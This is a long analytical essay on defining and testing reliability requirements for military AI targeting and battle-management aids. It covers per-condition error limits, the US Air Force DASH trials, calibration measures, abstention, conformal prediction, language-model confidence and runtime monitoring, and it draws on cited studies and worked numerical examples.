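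A classifier fails in this way because it learns whatever distinguishes the labelled objects in its training images. In a desert, a vehicle is a dark shape with a sharp shadow on pale ground, and a model can do very well by relying on that contrast. Among trees or under snow, the contrast may disappear. A different sensor changes the resolution or what brightness represents, as when an infrared camera shows a warm engine as a bright patch. Camouflage hides the outline, and a new enemy brings vehicles that were not in the training set. The model still produces an answer in each case, because it has learned to sort images into the categories it was given, not to detect when an image is unlike anything in its training data.

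The Philippine figure of "30% accuracy" could mean several things. If it meant that sensitivity fell to 30% while the false-positive rate stayed at 1%, the aid in the launcher search would mark 15 launchers and 100 other vehicles. Analysts might notice that most marks were wrong, but they would have no way of noticing the 35 launchers the aid had missed.

Poor labels also cause problems, in testing as well as training. Maven's managers first used volunteers from the armed services to label images, and Manson reports that the results were inconsistent and that some volunteers scrawled expletives on the pictures. Labelling errors especially affect test results when targets are rare. If labellers wrongly tag one truck in a thousand as a launcher, the test set for the launcher search gains ten false launchers in addition to the 50 real ones. An aid that correctly ignores nearly all of the ten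 would then appear to have a sensitivity of 79% when it really has 95%.

The Maven team also struggled to decide how good its AI needed to be, partly because it had no baseline for human analysts. *Measuring Reliability*, a guidance card for British defence projects made with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, requires an AI system that replaces people or an established method to perform at least as reliably as they did. To apply this rule when AI replaces people, a project must first measure how reliable those people are. People would not always do better than the AI. In Somalia, an early Maven algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no human had seen.

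### Setting limits for each condition

The requirement should specify the operational design domain and set error limits for each condition within it, because an average over all conditions can hide poor performance in one of them. Suppose the requirement is an average sensitivity of at least 90%, and the test images show nine-tenths of the launchers in desert and the rest in snow. An aid that finds 97% of the launchers in desert and 30% of those in snow averages just over 90% and passes, but in a winter search it would find only about 15 of 50 launchers in snow.

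The following limits for the launcher search are invented to show what a better requirement looks like. Each row assumes 50 launchers among 10,000 vehicles.

| Condition | Minimum sensitivity | Maximum false-positive rate | Expected marks at these limits | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert, clear sky | 95% | 0.05% | 47 launchers, 5 others | 90% |
| Woodland, clear sky | 80% | 0.1% | 40 launchers, 10 others | 80% |
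| Snow, clear sky | 70% | 0.1% | 35 launchers, 10 others | 78% |
| Towns, clear sky | 80% | 0.02% | 40 launchers, 2 others | 95% |
| Thick cloud | None | No marks allowed | The aid reports the area as not searched | Does not apply |

The limits are looser in woodland and snow because the task is harder there, and a commander may prefer an aid that finds 35 launchers to having no aid. The limit on false marks is stricter in towns because a mistaken strike there would probably kill more civilians. People in the US military described a similar distinction to Manson, who told Hendrix that an error at sea means hitting water while an error in a city means hitting civilians. In thick cloud, the aid has to detect that it cannot do the job.

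The testing needed to meet such a requirement grows quickly with the number of conditions. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, two sensors and two seasons make 48 combinations, and each needs enough test images to support its error rate. Few programmes could afford that. They can merge combinations that engineers have reason to think alike, or they can shrink the domain. They should not assume that an untested combination will resemble a tested one, and should keep it outside the domain until someone has tested it.

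*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) explains why the Pentagon's usual measure of maturity, Technology Readiness Levels, doesn't catch this problem. The levels run from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operation. A prototype can reach level 7 through a demonstration in an operational environment, and an AI model may pass that demonstration and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. A radio that works on one hillside will probably work on the next, but a target-recognition model that works in clear weather may fail in fog, and its developers may be unable to predict which conditions will make it fail.

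Some error limits are easier to meet by changing the hardware. Manson describes Maven's efforts to recognize Chinese ships, which included a large Pentagon effort to collect images that began in 2023. The algorithms eventually identified a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But on small drone boats with a single camera, one splash of seawater on the lens could interrupt the tracking. A second lens would probably improve reliability on those boats more than another year of training data.

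The domain will also change in ways nobody can specify in advance, as it did when tanks began to lose their turrets. A requirement can therefore limit how long the developer has to restore the error rates after a new vehicle or season appears. *Point, click, destroy* mentions that training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, so the time limit has to cover collecting and labelling images as well as training the model. Each retrained version also has to pass the tests for all the old conditions, since a model retrained to detect tanks in snow may have become worse at detecting them on sand.

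### Repeatability of language models

A language model can give different answers to the same question, whereas an image classifier will normally give the same answer when it receives the same picture twice. The language model writes its reply one piece of a word at a time, choosing each piece from several likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most likely piece, which removes most of the randomness. But rewording a question can still change the answer, even when a person would consider the two versions identical.

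Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) measured both effects in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They gave five models a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and asked each to recommend a course of action to the American president. The models could answer in their own words, as they would for a real staff, whereas earlier studies had made models choose from a fixed list of actions.

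The researchers compared the free-form answers using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. They subtracted each score from 1, so that identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. They first tested the measure on deliberately altered texts. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, reordering words and sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the form 0.37. They therefore took a score of 0.25 or more to mean that two answers differed in substance.

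In the main experiment, each model answered the same prompt 20 times at its default temperature, and the researchers averaged the scores of all 190 pairs of answers. They repeated this 20 times for each model. All five models' answers differed by far more than wording. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. The answers became more alike when the researchers gave the model a fixed first answer to build on and added a second stage to the crisis, in which an American ship misfires and causes Chinese casualties.

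The researchers then set the temperature to zero and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording could produce more inconsistency than random sampling had. This result is more troubling for a military user because lowering the temperature does not solve the problem. Two officers who describe the same crisis in their own words may unknowingly receive different advice.

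A high inconsistency score does not show that the advice was bad, because two different plans can both be sound, and two human staffs would probably differ as well. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) comes closer to measuring harm. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises, set in three regions, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 played the governments and chose military actions over several turns. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average score for simulated civilian casualties also rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that a single-turn test would miss.

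The models in both studies date from 2023 to 2025, so their figures should not be applied to current models. None had been adapted for military use. Drinkall's comparison still shows that replacing one model with another can change the advice considerably, even if the rest of the software stays the same. Such replacements happen often. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. They argue that this shortens evaluation when it matters most, because the models' reliability varies enormously by task. They cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. An aid that depends on such a model needs tests that a programme office can rerun within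 30 days.

A repeatability requirement should depend on the kind of answer. In the launcher search, an analyst might ask which launchers are within 20 kilometres of a certain road. This question has one correct answer, so every wording should produce the same list. A tester can have officers write ten versions of the question, put each to the aid ten times, and count the launchers that appear in some lists but not in others. If one list has 12 launchers and another has ten of those plus three more, the two share ten out of 15, an overlap of 67%, which is unacceptable for a question of fact. To improve consistency, the language model can translate the question into a database query, which ordinary software then runs. The model can still mistranslate the question, but the analyst can inspect the query.

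When an officer asks for ways to attack the launchers, varied proposals are useful. The requirement should be that every proposal is workable and lawful, not that the answers are identical. The US Air Force has tried to measure part of this.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Software companies and a team of Air Force programmers build tools for one step of battle management, and military personnel try them in a simulated fight.

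In the first DASH sprint, in April 2025, battle managers had to work out which actions against a given object were possible, permissible and desirable. According to the Air Force's official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), they worked through one scenario without help, then a similar one with the new tools. With the tools they decided seven times faster on average, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par with human error". Some of the gain in speed may be due to practice, because the battle managers used the tools second.

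In the second trial, in July 2025, the tools had to choose the best available weapon for each target. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, again said the error rates were similar to people's. For one company, correcting a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%.

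At machine scale, error rates like these produce many invalid solutions. If a tool produces 6,000 solutions and 70% are valid, 1,800 are invalid, or about 90 for every problem. If 90% are valid, 600 are still invalid. The tools also ranked their solutions, and a busy battle manager will look mainly at the top few. The error rate among the highest-ranked solutions therefore matters most, but the Air Force has not published it.

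Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs the trials, was more cautious than the official statements. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the general said the machine produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while humans produced three in 16 minutes, but added that the machine's were not necessarily all viable. The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general described a tool that assigned a weapon with an infrared seeker without accounting for cloud, which can block the seeker's view. This is another failure of the operational design domain. The recommendation would have been fine on a clear day, and a tired officer could easily have approved it.

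The third trial, in September 2025, produced the most quoted result. Teams from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan whole courses of action, such as a long-range strike or the relocation of aircraft from a damaged base. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97% of the best tool's proposals were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those produced by people. People took about 19 minutes, while the tools took less than one.

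The result is impressive, and there is no reason to doubt that the best tool beat these people at this task. It is less clear how far the result applies to other tasks. The 97% figure is for the best tool only, while the 48% figure is for the human participants in general. The Air Force did the scoring itself and has not published its criteria, the number of plans or the other tools' results.

Ohlund gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, and one participant was a junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, which the software retained but people forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had also converted all the documents into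 a form its software could read. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

The treatment of weather is perhaps the most important limitation. The simulation could not fully include it, so organizers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The tools in the previous trial had failed to account for cloud, and a tool could score 97% in the third trial without having learned to account for it.

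The human score also shows a weakness in the rule that an aid must be at least as reliable as the people it replaces. A tool whose plans failed 40% of the time would easily meet that rule if it were compared with these participants. The requirement should compare the aid with competent staff doing a task they have trained for, and should also set an absolute limit on the error rate.

Trials in 2026 have moved on to combinations of tools, but neither of the two accounts cited here includes an error rate. In May, the Air Force linked three tools from different companies, so that one identified possible actions, the next matched weapons to them and the last built a full course of action. An officer said the team could now complete five or six tasks in the time one had taken. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund reported a large gain in speed and said analysis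 of the data was continuing. According to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, software in the latest DASH trial showed operators and developers measurements of the process in real time.

Error rates matter more in a chain of tools than in a single tool. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, and no later step corrects an earlier mistake, the final plan is right only 73% of the time. If each tool is right 97% of the time, the plan is right 91% of the time. A programme therefore needs an error limit for the whole chain as well as for each tool, and it should set the chain's limit first because that determines how accurate each tool has to be.

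### Whether better metrics make an aid reliable in use

CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* raises a reasonable objection to relying on these measurements. A developer who has to meet a target score will work to improve that score, even if the aid becomes no more reliable in use. The test images were taken in the past, and the enemy will look different next year. Commanders who see a good score may also be tempted to use the aid for untested tasks. Manson's research on Maven found repeated examples of AI that could fail because someone had given it faulty data or used it beyond its capacity.

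Browne and Bailey point out that an AI may work well in isolation but confuse its operators, in which case nobody can be confident of its performance in the field. One example is the medical software Tate describes, which found cancers in experiments but did not help in clinics.

Much of the objection is an argument for better metrics. A single accuracy figure, an average across conditions and a rate per video frame all deserve suspicion. Limits on sensitivity and false marks are much harder to meet without building a better aid when both are measured in snow, per vehicle, and at the true ratio of launchers to trucks. Browne and Bailey themselves propose requiring tests with people in the loop as well as tests of the machine alone. For the launcher search, testing with people would mean counting the launchers and trucks on the analysts' final list after four hours of work.

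The objection is right that good test figures cannot guarantee good results in a war whose conditions nobody foresaw, but an aid that tests poorly will almost certainly perform badly there. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the aid wrongly marks about 100 trucks. The analysts must reject at least 95 of them, at 98 seconds per mark, to keep the number that reach the target list to five or fewer. With a rate of 0.05%, at most about five trucks would reach the list even if the analysts approved every mark without looking.

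## Confidence estimates and the option to abstain

If an aid meets the stricter limit on false marks, the analysts have time for a second look at about half of its 53 marks. A confidence figure beside each mark can help them choose which marks to look at again, provided that marks with low figures are wrong more often.

A confidence estimate can also mislead badly. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a test that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described in 2021. Engineers first gave an experimental target-recognition program data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When they switched to a sensor used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right only about 25% of the time. Simpson was more worried by its 90% confidence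 and called the program "confidently wrong". He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

Although the case is well known, Simpson gave few details about it. He didn't say how many images were used, and the 90% could be the program's average confidence or the share of images on which its confidence was high. Military Times later described the 25% as a result "in real conditions", although Simpson was describing a test.

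Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to recognize 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images. Networks trained at one viewing angle were right 83% to 89% of the time at that angle, 58% of the time at an angle 15 degrees away, and 26% of the time at 45 degrees. When the training set included most but not all of the vehicles at the new angle, the networks mostly mistook the missing vehicles for types they had seen at that angle. An aid usually has the viewing angle before it analyses the image, so designers can make it abstain when that angle is too far from those in its training data, whatever its confidence.

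### Measuring calibration

Defence organizations already ask, in general terms, for systems that report their confidence honestly. DAIS, a British and American research programme, recommends "uncertainty-aware" systems in *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*. A European Defence Agency annex includes a toolkit for testing whether a system can signal that it is guessing. Neither text specifies a measure or a limit, so neither yet sets a requirement.

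The property to measure is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of cases in which the system is right. If an aid makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, then 80 should be correct, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Two measures are common. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

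Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²,

where *N* is the number of marks, *p* is the stated confidence of a mark, and *y* is 1 if the mark is a launcher and 0 if it is not. To find the expected calibration error (ECE), a tester sorts the marks into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |*c* − *a*|,

where *n* is the number of marks in a group, *c* their average confidence and *a* the share that are correct. Zero is the best possible value of both measures.

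Suppose an early prototype for the launcher search makes 100 marks:

| Stated confidence | Marks | Launchers among them | Share correct | Gap | Share of marks × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| All | 100 | 46 | 0.46 | | ECE = 0.23 |

In the Brier score, each launcher marked at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and each truck marked at 0.9 adds 0.81. The score is 0.283. An aid that showed 0.5 beside every mark would do better, scoring 0.25, so the prototype's figures are worse than giving no information.

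A low ECE is not enough. If the prototype showed 0.46 beside every mark, its ECE would be zero, but the analysts could not tell which marks to check. They could if it showed 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for the three groups, and its ECE would still be zero. The Brier score distinguishes the two cases, at 0.248 for the first and 0.224 for the second.

ECE is also an average, so a small group with a large gap hardly affects it. Guo and colleagues suggest also reporting the largest gap when reliable confidence is essential. For a targeting aid, it seems best to set a separate limit on the gap in the most confident group, because those are the marks a hurried analyst will pass on. To measure a share of around 90% to within three points, with 95% confidence, testers need about 380 marks in that group alone. One launcher search produces 53 marks across all groups, so the test would take the equivalent of at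 least eight searches for each set of conditions.

### Turning a raw score into a probability

An image classifier gives each class a raw score, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest number, if read as the probability that the classifier is right, is often too high. Guo and colleagues found that large networks were especially overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still lower the loss, the number that training tries to minimize, by raising the network's confidence without making it more accurate on new images.

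The simplest correction is temperature scaling. Engineers divide every raw score *z* by a single number *T*, the temperature, before they apply softmax:

probability of class *k* = exp(*zₖ* / *T*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*),

where the sum runs over all classes. Language models use the same operation to control how random their answers are. If a vehicle scores 4 as a launcher and 1 as a truck, its probability of being a launcher is 95% at a temperature of 1 and 82% at a temperature of 2. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled images that they kept out of training. On a standard collection of photographs in 100 classes, this one number cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

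Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest score, so it cannot make a classifier more accurate, but it can change how many vehicles the aid marks. If the aid marks every vehicle with a probability above 0.9, the vehicle in the example loses its mark when the temperature rises from 1 to 2. The developer therefore has to repeat the tests for missed launchers and false marks after recalibrating.

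Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled images come from the same source as the images the classifier will meet later. So for the launcher search, the labelled set, like the test set, must keep the true ratio of launchers to other vehicles, and a temperature fitted to desert images may be quite wrong for snow. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) summarizes earlier research that found accuracy and calibration both get worse when the data change, as Simpson described.

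### The probability at which acting is justified

Calibration matters because a commander has to weigh two kinds of error. Suppose that attacking a truck by mistake is nine times as bad as leaving a launcher alone, and call the cost of leaving a launcher 1. If a mark has a probability *p* of being a launcher, then

expected cost of acting = 9 × (1 − *p*),

expected cost of waiting = 1 × *p*.

Suppose a false alert does nine times as much harm as a missed threat, and let *p* be the probability that the threat is real. The expected harm from alerting equals the expected harm from not alerting when *p* is 0.9, so an alert is justified only above that value. In general, the threshold is the harm from a false alert divided by the sum of the harms from a false alert and a missed threat, here 9 / (9 + 1).

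The rule works only if the aid's stated probability matches how often its marks are right. Suppose the aid shows slightly more than 0.9 but such marks are right only 60% of the time, as in the prototype's top group. Acting then has an expected loss of 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, while waiting has an expected loss of 0.6. A commander who followed the rule would act, even though acting has six times the expected loss. Over the 50 marks in that group, the expected loss would be 180 from acting and 30 from waiting. More training in the rule would not help, because the commander already applies it correctly and the error is in the aid's figure.

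Underconfidence is also harmful. If the aid shows 0.7 for marks that are right 95% of the time, the commander waits, with an expected loss of 0.95, when acting would have an expected loss of 0.45. The wrong choice adds 0.5 per mark, compared with 3.0 in the overconfident case. With these values, it is reasonable to limit overconfidence more strictly than underconfidence.

The ratio of nine to one is a judgment about lives and military risk, not a quantity an engineer can measure, and it will differ between an empty desert and a town. The aid should therefore display the probability and leave the threshold to the commander. The law of war also restricts attacks when the nature of a target is in doubt, even when the ratio is favourable.

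### Declining to answer

Besides acting or dismissing the vehicle, the commander can often have someone look more closely. Suppose a closer look always settles the question and carries a loss of 0.2 on the same scale. Acting is then the best choice if the probability is above about 0.98, dismissing the vehicle is best if it is below 0.2, and a closer look is best in between. In that middle range, the aid is most useful if it abstains, meaning that it gives no answer and refers the vehicle to a person.

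Testers measure abstention by coverage, the share of cases the aid answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. They vary the confidence required for an answer and plot selective risk against coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses this risk–coverage curve to evaluate scientific question-answering and summarizes it by the area under the curve, where smaller is better. When the prototype keeps only its most confident marks, it answers 50% of cases and gets 40% of those wrong. The error rate rises to 47.5% at 80% coverage and 54% at full coverage. None of these three error rates is close to tolerable, so the aid needs a better model, not just a better threshold.

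The curve depends only on the order of the confidence figures. Temperature scaling would not move the prototype's three points, because it changes the figures without reordering the groups. A system can therefore have a good curve and poorly calibrated probabilities, or the reverse, so the requirement has to cover both.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) gives an example of how to set the threshold. The classifier sorted small photographs into ten classes and was right 92.9% of the time. Gogulapati tried a list of possible thresholds on 1,000 labelled images and calculated a cautious upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers for each threshold. Gogulapati then chose the threshold that accepted the most images while keeping the bound under 5%. On 10,000 new images, the best rule accepted 84.8% and was wrong on 2.05% of those accepted.

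With only 250 labelled images, two of the five scoring methods could not support the 5% limit at any threshold. The more elaborate methods, which also measured how far an image was from familiar examples, did worse than plain confidence scores. These results come from one network and one set of clean photographs, and Gogulapati notes that the bound holds only for images from the same source.

These figures also show that abstention makes people check many correct answers. The classifier made 708 errors in all, about 174 of them among the accepted answers. Of the roughly 1,520 images it referred to a person, it would therefore have been wrong on about 530 and right on about 980, so nearly two-thirds of the human checks would have confirmed the classifier's answer.

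In the launcher search, the analysts would not have time for abstention at this rate. If the aid abstained on 15% of 10,000 vehicles, they would have 1,500 to review, which would take 75 hours at three minutes each, and they have four hours. Even a 2% rate would take ten hours. After reviewing the 53 marks, they have time for 27 more vehicles, so the aid can abstain on at most about 0.27% of the total. This may be achievable because most vehicles in a real search are easy to dismiss, but only a test on field images can show whether it is.

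An aid can meet an error limit by always abstaining, unless the requirement also limits how often it abstains. (Gogulapati treats the error rate in that case as undefined, not zero.) A better requirement for the launcher search would be that, in open desert under a clear sky, the aid shall abstain on no more than 25 of 10,000 vehicles while staying within its limits on missed launchers and false marks. The tester should count a launcher in the abstained group as found only if the analysts have time to reach it. Because they may run out of time, the aid should list the abstentions with the most likely launchers first.

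When cloud hides a whole district and the aid reports it as not searched, a satellite or a drone must make another pass. The display must distinguish "no answer" from "no launcher", whether the aid abstains on one vehicle or on a district, or the analysts will read an abstention as an all-clear.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to decide when to abstain that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The aid lists every class that remains plausible instead of naming one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a procedure that works with any classifier. For a guarantee of 90%, engineers might proceed as follows:

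1. Collect 99 labelled images that the classifier did not train on.
2. For each image, take the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class and subtract it from 1. A high result means that the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.75.
4. For each new vehicle, list all classes with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

If a new vehicle has a 0.55 probability of being a launcher, 0.30 of being a crane and 0.15 of being a fuel truck, the list is "launcher or crane" and an analyst has to examine the vehicle. If the probability of a launcher is 0.97, the list has one entry and the aid can mark the vehicle without an analyst.

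The proof assumes that the new vehicle comes from the same source as the 99 labelled ones, so its result is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the ranking. It falls within the first 90 places at least 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the correct class is on the list. This guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, but a poor classifier gives long lists, and a list of every vehicle type doesn't help the user identify the vehicle.

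The guarantee applies only to the average over all vehicles. Like plain accuracy, that average can reach 99.5% even if the aid leaves "launcher" off the list for all 50 launchers. To prevent this, engineers can calibrate each class separately, which here requires a supply of labelled launchers. Errors may also be concentrated in the one-entry lists, so fewer than 90% of those lists may be correct.

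The guarantee may also leave out objects that the software never detects, since an aid has to find a vehicle in the image before it can classify it. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews conformal methods for object detectors and finds that the guarantee accounts for missed objects only in certain designs, for example when engineers calibrate the detection threshold itself. A buyer should ask whether the "90%" refers to all launchers on the ground or only to those the software has found.

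The most serious weakness for military use is the assumption that new data resemble the labelled data. When they do not, the new result is no longer equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking, so the proof no longer applies. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease using records from a hospital in India, and aimed for lists that contained the correct diagnosis 90% of the time. The lists contained it 80% to 98% of the time for other patients from the same records, but only 21% to 25% of the time for 97 patients from a hospital in Boston. Recalibration had brought the models' ECE to 0.022 or less, but it rose to between 0.68 and 0.76 on the Boston patients.

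The test was harsh because the Boston group was small, far fewer of its members had the disease, and its records lacked seven of the 24 inputs. But data on enemy forces will not be convenient either. A military buyer should be concerned that the lists did not grow longer as a warning. Three of the five models still gave a single diagnosis for at least 93% of the Boston patients, so an analyst who took short lists as a sign of certainty would not have noticed the problem.

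A software update, like a new battlefield, can invalidate a model's calibration. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) proves that the usual guarantee can fail if the model's configuration changes after calibration, and constructs a case in which the correct answer is never on the list. A programme that replaces its models within 30 days of each release therefore has to recalibrate on the same schedule.

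Researchers have developed partial repairs. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) adjust the threshold using unlabelled images from the new conditions, which recovers some of the lost coverage but makes the lists longer. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study on COVID-19 data, an adaptive method restored the average coverage but made the lists much less informative. For the launcher search, longer lists mean more vehicles for the analysts to examine, and they have time for only 27. The guarantee is useful inside the operational design domain, but a separate runtime monitor is still needed to detect when the aid has left that domain.

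### How well language models state their confidence

An officer can ask a language model to state its confidence in an assessment as a percentage. The model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its answer, and the number may not match any internal probability.

The confidence percentages that language models state are too high on average. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put six sets of questions to 11 models, which stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on how hard the question was. In one set, the models had to guess the age at which a person would die and state the chance that their guess was close. When "close" meant within one year, they stated 34% and the true chance was 10%. When it meant within 20 years, they stated 81% and the true chance was 92%. This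 pattern is a problem for a military staff, which most needs a warning when the question is hard.

Models trained to reason step by step were much better calibrated on this set, with an average ECE of 0.04 against 0.15 for the others. But good calibration on answerable questions does not ensure that a model will decline an unanswerable one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. An officer would be asking this kind of question if he asked where a brigade's launchers went last night and no sensor had covered them. Training for reasoning made the models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, and larger models were hardly better than small ones.

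Calibration varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. A programme office cannot assume that a cheaper or newer model from the same company will be as well calibrated as the one it tested.

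Small models matter to the military because they can run on a vehicle or drone without a link to a data centre, but their stated confidence appears nearly worthless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters give nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of a model's internal probabilities is a much better guide to its errors, so developers who have access to those probabilities should use it.

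Highly capable models can still be overconfident. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. After checks, 87 problems remained. The model's average forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine problems, or 10%, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.51. Solving nine open problems is a considerable feat, but a commander who relied on the forecasts would have planned on about 54.

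The study's design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because a list of problems that a model rates as promising will include many it has overrated. A forecast about a long piece of research also differs from confidence in an answer already given. Still, the forecasts were useful for ranking. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, and only five of the other 70.

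None of these studies used military questions, and most of the models are no longer the latest. They still support a fairly strict requirement that the aid should not show an officer a language model's percentage as a probability until testers have compared it with how often the model's answers are right on the same kind of question. If answers stated at 90% are right 60% of the time, the aid should display 60%. For questions about a mark in the launcher search, an easier solution is for the language model to repeat the image classifier's calibrated figure without adding its own.

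### Whether a cautious display teaches better judgment

One recent result seems to count against requiring calibration. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They first practised with feedback, then saw the predictions of a network that was 94% accurate, and finally judged new images on their own. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. A second saw well-calibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the predicted category.

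Only the group with the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its members, who had begun with far too many extreme judgments, made fewer of them, and their calibration error on a Brier-based scale fell from about 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them.

The finding has little bearing on the requirement for a decision aid. The experiment measured what people had learned after the network was removed, while an analyst in the launcher search decides with the aid's figure on the screen. A figure that understates the aid's accuracy distorts that decision. For example, a commander who sees 0.7 beside marks that are right 95% of the time might let launchers escape. The participants were also novices, so the experiment did not test whether trained analysts would benefit. An armed force can still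 use the effect by showing understated figures in training software and calibrated ones in operations.

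## Detecting and reporting errors during use

When conditions change, an aid's confidence figures can become wrong without looking any different, and a busy analyst is unlikely to notice. A runtime monitor is a separate check that looks for such errors during use and warns when the aid's output may be wrong.

### Four kinds of failure

One of the European Defence Agency's use cases describes the failure of a decision support system. A country watches its airspace with a mesh of radars, cameras and microphones, and AI software manages the sensors, tracks hostile drones and directs weapons against them. When a fault or a lost connection cuts off one or more sensors, operators who are used to a full picture must piece one together by talking to each other. Their workload rises and decisions take longer, which may cost lives. The agency proposes training individuals and teams frequently, with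 different combinations of sensors missing.

Such training helps only if the operators know which sensors they have lost, and the use case does not specify how they find out. On a screen, a failed microphone can look the same as a working one under a quiet sky. The machine therefore has to report the loss, and the check it needs depends on the kind of failure.

Engineers detect stopped components by having each sensor and program send a short signal every few seconds, with a separate program that raises an alarm when a signal is late. But a program can keep sending signals while it produces nonsense, so a better self-test for the launcher search would also run a stored image of a known launcher through the aid every few minutes and confirm that the aid marks it.

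An input can also be missing or degraded while every component works. A satellite pass that should deliver 400 image tiles might deliver 380, or haze might blur half of them. Input checks compare what arrived with what was expected and measure properties such as sharpness and brightness. The European Defence Agency recommends checking data sets for empty values, gaps in coverage and disagreement with a trusted source, and the same checks would work on a live feed. A complete but outdated record would pass most of these checks, so the system also needs to check each record's age.

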